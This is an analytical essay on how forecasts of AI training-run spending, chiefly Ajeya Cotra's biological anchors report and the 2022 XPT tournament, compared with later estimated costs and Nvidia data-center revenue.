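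After the news, Morningstar expected data-center sales to jump to $7.6 billion in the quarter to July and thought Nvidia could sustain that level for the rest of the year. Sales reached $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Nvidia (2024). Five years of growth at Morningstar's new forecast rate would have brought yearly data-center revenue to about $56 billion in fiscal 2028. Nvidia (2026) reported $62.3 billion for the three months to January 2026 alone.

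## Forecasters who saw the same evidence and disagreed

Two other sets of forecasts from before ChatGPT were about the cost of the largest training run, which makes them easier to check than investors' guesses about Nvidia's profits. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, expected someone to spend $1 billion on a run by 2025. In 2022, participants in a large forecasting tournament expected the largest run of 2024 to cost between $35 million and $60 million. They had access to Cotra's report, and some of them cited it.

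### Spending in Cotra's model

Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began with the training compute this would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew that number, so she spread her probability over several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. For each later year she compared two quantities:

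affordable compute = willingness to spend × operations per dollar

required compute = requirement in 2020 ÷ gain from better algorithms since 2020

A developer can train the system once it can afford more compute than training requires. Because the requirement was uncertain, the model gave a probability for each year, reaching 46% by 2050.

Willingness to spend is the most a developer would pay for one training run. Multiplying it by ten buys as much extra computation as making chips ten times cheaper. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, so it would take more than eight years of progress in chips to match a tenfold increase in budget. For 2025 she multiplied a budget of $1 billion by 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, which gives 4 × 10^26 operations.

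No other variable in Cotra's model affects willingness to spend. Better algorithms make the goal cheaper to reach but don't lead anyone to raise a budget, so she had to choose the spending path herself.

Rose Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasons for forecasting a $1 billion training run by 2025. Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 meant doubling the cost every six months, which she considered consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, whose cost she put at roughly $1 million. Ten doublings in five years would raise that to about $1 billion.

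She also believed that several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a training run, even if it produced only promising research or a modest commercial benefit. She guessed that companies already had secret models trained with two to eight times as much compute as AlphaStar.

Cotra assumed that after 2025 companies would see a chance of building a transformative model, and she estimated how much they could raise to do it. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, and she thought one of them might borrow between a tenth and half of its value. A company could then spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by 2040. She expected the whole project to cost two to ten times as much as the computing for its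 final training run, so she settled on $100 billion for the run.

Going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra gave the doubling time as "about two years" in the report and entered 2.5 in the model. She expected growth to slow later and capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Carey had used the same ceiling for the US government in 2018 and expected the trend to reach it by mid-2024. Cotra's path would reach it in the mid-2040s at the earliest, twenty years later, mainly because she assumed much slower growth after 2025.

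Cotra updated her forecasts in August 2022. After a stock market fall that hit technology companies especially hard, a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" to her. But she now thought computing was much cheaper than she had assumed. Nvidia's newer A100 chip did two to three times as much per dollar as the chip in her earlier estimate, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers used more of their chips' capacity than she had assumed. These corrections raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar, almost ten times the old figure. She also moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

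### The tournament and its question about spending

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, who had records of accurate short-term predictions in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI, on other threats to humanity, or on such threats in general. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. Hadshar explains that for dates after 2030, the institute scored people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts, because the outcomes were too far off to wait for.

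One of the 172 questions was how much developers would spend "on compute in the largest AI experiment" by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if no authoritative source existed. Answers came from 31 or 32 superforecasters and at most about 20 experts, only five to seven of whom specialized in AI.

Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the median forecast for the cost of the largest run in 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The typical superforecaster saw only a 5% chance that it would cost more than $70 million.

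The superforecasters' median for 2030 was $100 million, and their typical high-end figure, with a 5% chance of being exceeded, was $250 million. Daniel Kokotajlo gave both numbers after the institute's Josh Rosenberg corrected an earlier mistake of Kokotajlo's. In Hadshar's comparison with Cotra, the spending superforecasters predicted doubles every 8.4 years from 2024. This implies a median of about $300 million for 2050, because $35 million would double just over three times in 26 years.

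Hadshar reports growth of 11% a year at the top of the superforecasters' range, which implies about $1 billion by 2050, roughly what Cotra had expected by 2025. That rate was also lower than the 14% a year that the market-research firm IDC had forecast in 2021 for AI spending as a whole. Experts allowed for somewhat faster growth, up to 19.5% a year. They had started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them during the discussions, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

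Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model and changed nothing else. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower spending growth accounted for more of that change than any other input.

### How the forecasts turned out

The training costs used to judge these forecasts are estimates. Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year*, a question on a public forecasting site, resolved at $178 million, apparently for 2024. That is plausible, because extending Cottier and colleagues' trend of 2.4-fold annual growth from GPT-4's release gives about $190 million. The figure used for 2025 is Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million, and the highest known cost was still in the hundreds of millions in mid-2026.

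| Date | Cotra in 2020 | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' high end | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | $20 million | | | $5 million (GPT-3) |
| End of 2021 | $80 million | | | About $10 million |
| End of 2024 | | $35 million | $70 million | About $180 million |
| 2025 | $1 billion | | | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| 2030 | $4 billion to $6 billion | $100 million | $250 million | |
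| 2050 | At most 1% of GDP | About $300 million | About $1 billion | |

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was about a fifth of the actual figure, and the experts' was a third. Grok 4, released in 2025, cost nearly twice the superforecasters' high-end forecast for 2030 and more than their median forecast for 2050.

Cotra's best guess for 2025 was about twice the actual figure, which fell between that guess and her conservative alternative of $300 million. Her forecasts for earlier years were much less accurate. GPT-3 cost a quarter of what she expected for 2020. She expected an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but in the autumn of 2022 tournament teams put the most expensive known runs at around $10 million. She had allowed for secret runs, but none of that size from 2021 or earlier has come to light. GPT-4, which finished training eight months after her deadline, cost half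 as much as she had forecast, on the usual estimate.

As of October 2022, Cotra's path was therefore far too high compared with the public record. This gave forecasters a fair reason to expect costs below $1 billion by 2025, but not to expect them to stay near $35 million.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reviewed the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It doesn't give the official answer to the spending question, but it finds that participants underestimated AI progress in general. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts in the field had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

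These errors don't reflect a general pessimism about technology, because the same people were too optimistic about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Group medians were more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. A forecaster could have applied that rule to spending, using the doubling times for training compute that Sevilla and colleagues published in early 2022, which were six months overall and ten months among the largest models. If chips kept improving at their slow recent rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million in April 2022 to about $260 million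 by the end of 2024 with the six-month doubling time, or $56 million with the ten-month one. Even the lower figure is above the superforecasters' median.

### What the teams wrote

According to their rationales, most participants arrived at their low forecasts by multiplying the cost of recent training runs by a modest factor. Those with higher forecasts followed Cotra and started from what companies or governments could afford, then assumed that spending would grow quickly toward that limit.

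One team wrote that costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years" and noted that Google's PaLM cost about as much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had years earlier. The team read the public record correctly, and this was the strongest argument for a low forecast. But two expensive runs several years apart are too few to establish a trend, especially when smaller models had grown steadily in between.

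Another team cited Carey's 2018 projection and reasoned that by 2023 or 2024 the old trend would require $200 billion for one run, more than even the largest companies could pay. The arithmetic was right, but it ruled out only a run of that size. A forecaster could accept it and still expect a run to cost as much as $20 billion, which was Carey's ceiling for private companies and almost 600 times the superforecasters' median.

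Teams also pointed to the weak economy. "The days of 'easy money' may be over," one team wrote, citing cuts at Meta and Google. Cotra had seen the same downturn but lowered her odds of a billion-dollar run only a little.

DeepMind's Chinchilla result, that developers had been training models on too little text, also contributed to low forecasts. One team argued that text was too scarce to train models much above 100 billion parameters, so developers would build smaller ones and use less compute. It predicted that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". But the same result meant that developers who could find enough text would get more for the money they spent on compute. By the time the tournament closed, OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 with about eight times PaLM's compute.

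Some participants doubted that the spending made commercial sense. One suggested that researchers had been "showing off" and that companies would soon come to their senses. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models, so that developers would get more capable systems for the same money. This assumes that a developer wants a fixed level of ability. If a better model can earn more, the developer may respond to cheaper computing by buying much more of it.

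The rationales for higher forecasts cite competition between companies with "deep pockets", a possible national project like the Manhattan Project, and the money AI products might earn. None of the rationales Hadshar quotes on this question mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment, the supercomputer it announced in 2020, GPT-3's paying customers or Nvidia's sales. The teams may have discussed these facts without writing them down. Still, the quoted arguments rely heavily on what past runs had cost and very little on what companies had already committed to spend.

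Cotra had treated unreleased models as a reason to expect a higher maximum, and the tournament's question explicitly counted them. Hadshar finds that participants paid them little attention. When unreleased models did come up, someone used them to argue for a lower forecast, which makes sense only if the judges would overlook runs that companies kept private.

Some participants also worked from poor data. On a related question about the price of computing, one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures, because many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. They therefore predicted future prices higher than those already available. Nobody has reported the same mistake on the spending question, but the error suggests that some forecasters had little time or expertise for questions about computing.

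The two sides also disagreed about what AI would become. Cotra's path after 2025 assumes that companies will see a transformative model as within reach and worth an enormous budget. In a survey taken between November 2022 and February 2023, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI, defined as world economic growth above 15% in a single year, a 3.75% chance by 2070. Someone who thinks such a model is that unlikely has little reason to forecast a $100 billion attempt to build one. Even if the two sides had agreed on how much cash Microsoft and Google had, much of the gap between their forecasts for 2050 would have remained.

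### Should Microsoft's billion have settled it?

Kokotajlo was the tournament's harshest critic. In an online exchange about Hadshar's comparison, he called the tournament's forecasters "in the dark about compute spending" and asked whether they had heard of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI or had any idea what GPT-4 cost.

Another commenter replied that the forecasts were low but "not ridiculous", since they dated from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, Microsoft's large investment and any serious information about GPT-4. Kokotajlo accepted the point about timing but argued that the 2019 deal was enough to justify higher forecasts. Microsoft had invested $1 billion, roughly half of it as computing, and GPT-3 had then convinced many people that scale worked. Yet even the highest forecasts for 2032 were for a training run that would use only about a quarter of that computing budget.

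His fraction was too low because he misread the highest forecasts. The correct high-end figure for 2030 is $250 million, which is half of the $500 million. His broader argument needs to be assessed separately for different dates.

Microsoft's deal was consistent with the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024. Even if OpenAI had spent the whole billion on computing, the usual share for final training runs would have paid for a run of only $10 million to $46 million in a typical year. OpenAI could have saved up for one much larger run, but nothing public in 2022 showed that it had. Its second deal with Microsoft, for up to $2 billion, was still secret. The commenter was right that a forecaster couldn't have known about GPT-4, which had already cost more than the $35 million expected for the end of 2024.

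The deal is stronger evidence that the forecasters were too confident. They gave only a 5% chance that a single run would cost more than $70 million, which was 7% of the money publicly promised to OpenAI. Google could also have paid for a $70 million run from its research budget without asking any investor.

Kokotajlo's criticism is most convincing for 2030 and 2050. A median of $100 million in 2030 requires companies with research budgets of about $20 billion a year to stop at half a percent of one year's budget, even after eight more years of research and competition. That could have happened if larger models had stopped improving or customers had lost interest. But a forecaster who wasn't sure either would happen should have given high figures much more probability, even without knowing about GPT-4.

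Kokotajlo erred in the other direction. The training cost in his 2021 scenario was several times too high for 2023, about as far off as the superforecasters were for 2024, but it was closer than the tournament's forecast to what happened by 2025.

### Was Cotra right for the right reasons?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's report in February 2026. His *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses figures from John Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on willingness to spend and the price of computing, and "more or less predicted the giant data center buildout". Their large mistake was about algorithms. Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Crox's figure is 200%.

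That difference matters because gains in compute and algorithms multiply. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. By Crox's figures it grew 10.7-fold, with actual compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Cotra's forecast included 1.3-fold growth from algorithms, which leaves about 2.8-fold growth in actual compute, so she was somewhat low there too. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would take 3.6 years at the rate she expected and just under two at Crox's.

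Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress than the study found, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a general goal. Later research found that progress was faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on this input. They predicted that required compute would halve every 1.6 years, while she assumed two to three and a half years. Their question covered only image recognition, though, so they may not have expected the same pace elsewhere.

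A published rebuttal to Alexander disputed the idea that one bad number had spoiled an otherwise sound model. It argued that much of the recent speedup came from reasoning models, the kind of change in method that the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected to make Cotra's calculation obsolete. It also objected to averaging over biological comparisons that might have nothing to do with AI. Alexander had considered reasoning models and judged their effect too small to matter against the many orders of magnitude in the model. Both agree that Cotra's date for transformative AI now looks much too late. Neither of the rebuttal's objections affects her spending forecast, because she chose it separately.

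Cotra's reasons for her spending forecast varied in quality. Her case for a six-month doubling time was weak. She thought it matched the recent pace, but the cost of the most expensive known training runs had barely risen since 2017.

Her argument about resources was much better. She noted that a few leaders at each large company could release tens of billions of dollars, and Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI depended on a handful of executives and its board. She was also right that companies would pay for very large runs before AI earned much. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million in a year when OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million. That spending is the best evidence that she understood something the tournament's forecasters missed, because it happened before ChatGPT could influence anyone's budget.

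Some of her success came from errors that canceled out. In 2020 she expected $1 billion to buy 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 at half that price, because each dollar bought about two and a half times as many operations as she had assumed. By this measure, her 2022 correction to computing prices went too far, since it implied almost four times as many operations per dollar as Grok 4's estimated cost does. Hadshar judged the correction against the price of the best chips, where it looks better, but developers don't get the full rated speed out of their chips during a run.

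Alexander gives Cotra too much credit for forecasting the data-center buildout. She forecast the cost of one training run, a small part of AI investment. Even if the project around her $1 billion run had cost ten times as much as the run, the top of her range, it would take more than 70 such projects to match the $720 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. She thought a single company might put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI by 2040 if it believed a transformative model was within reach. These four already plan to spend an average of $180 billion each. Much of the computing they are building will run models for customers, a cost her forecasting model leaves out.
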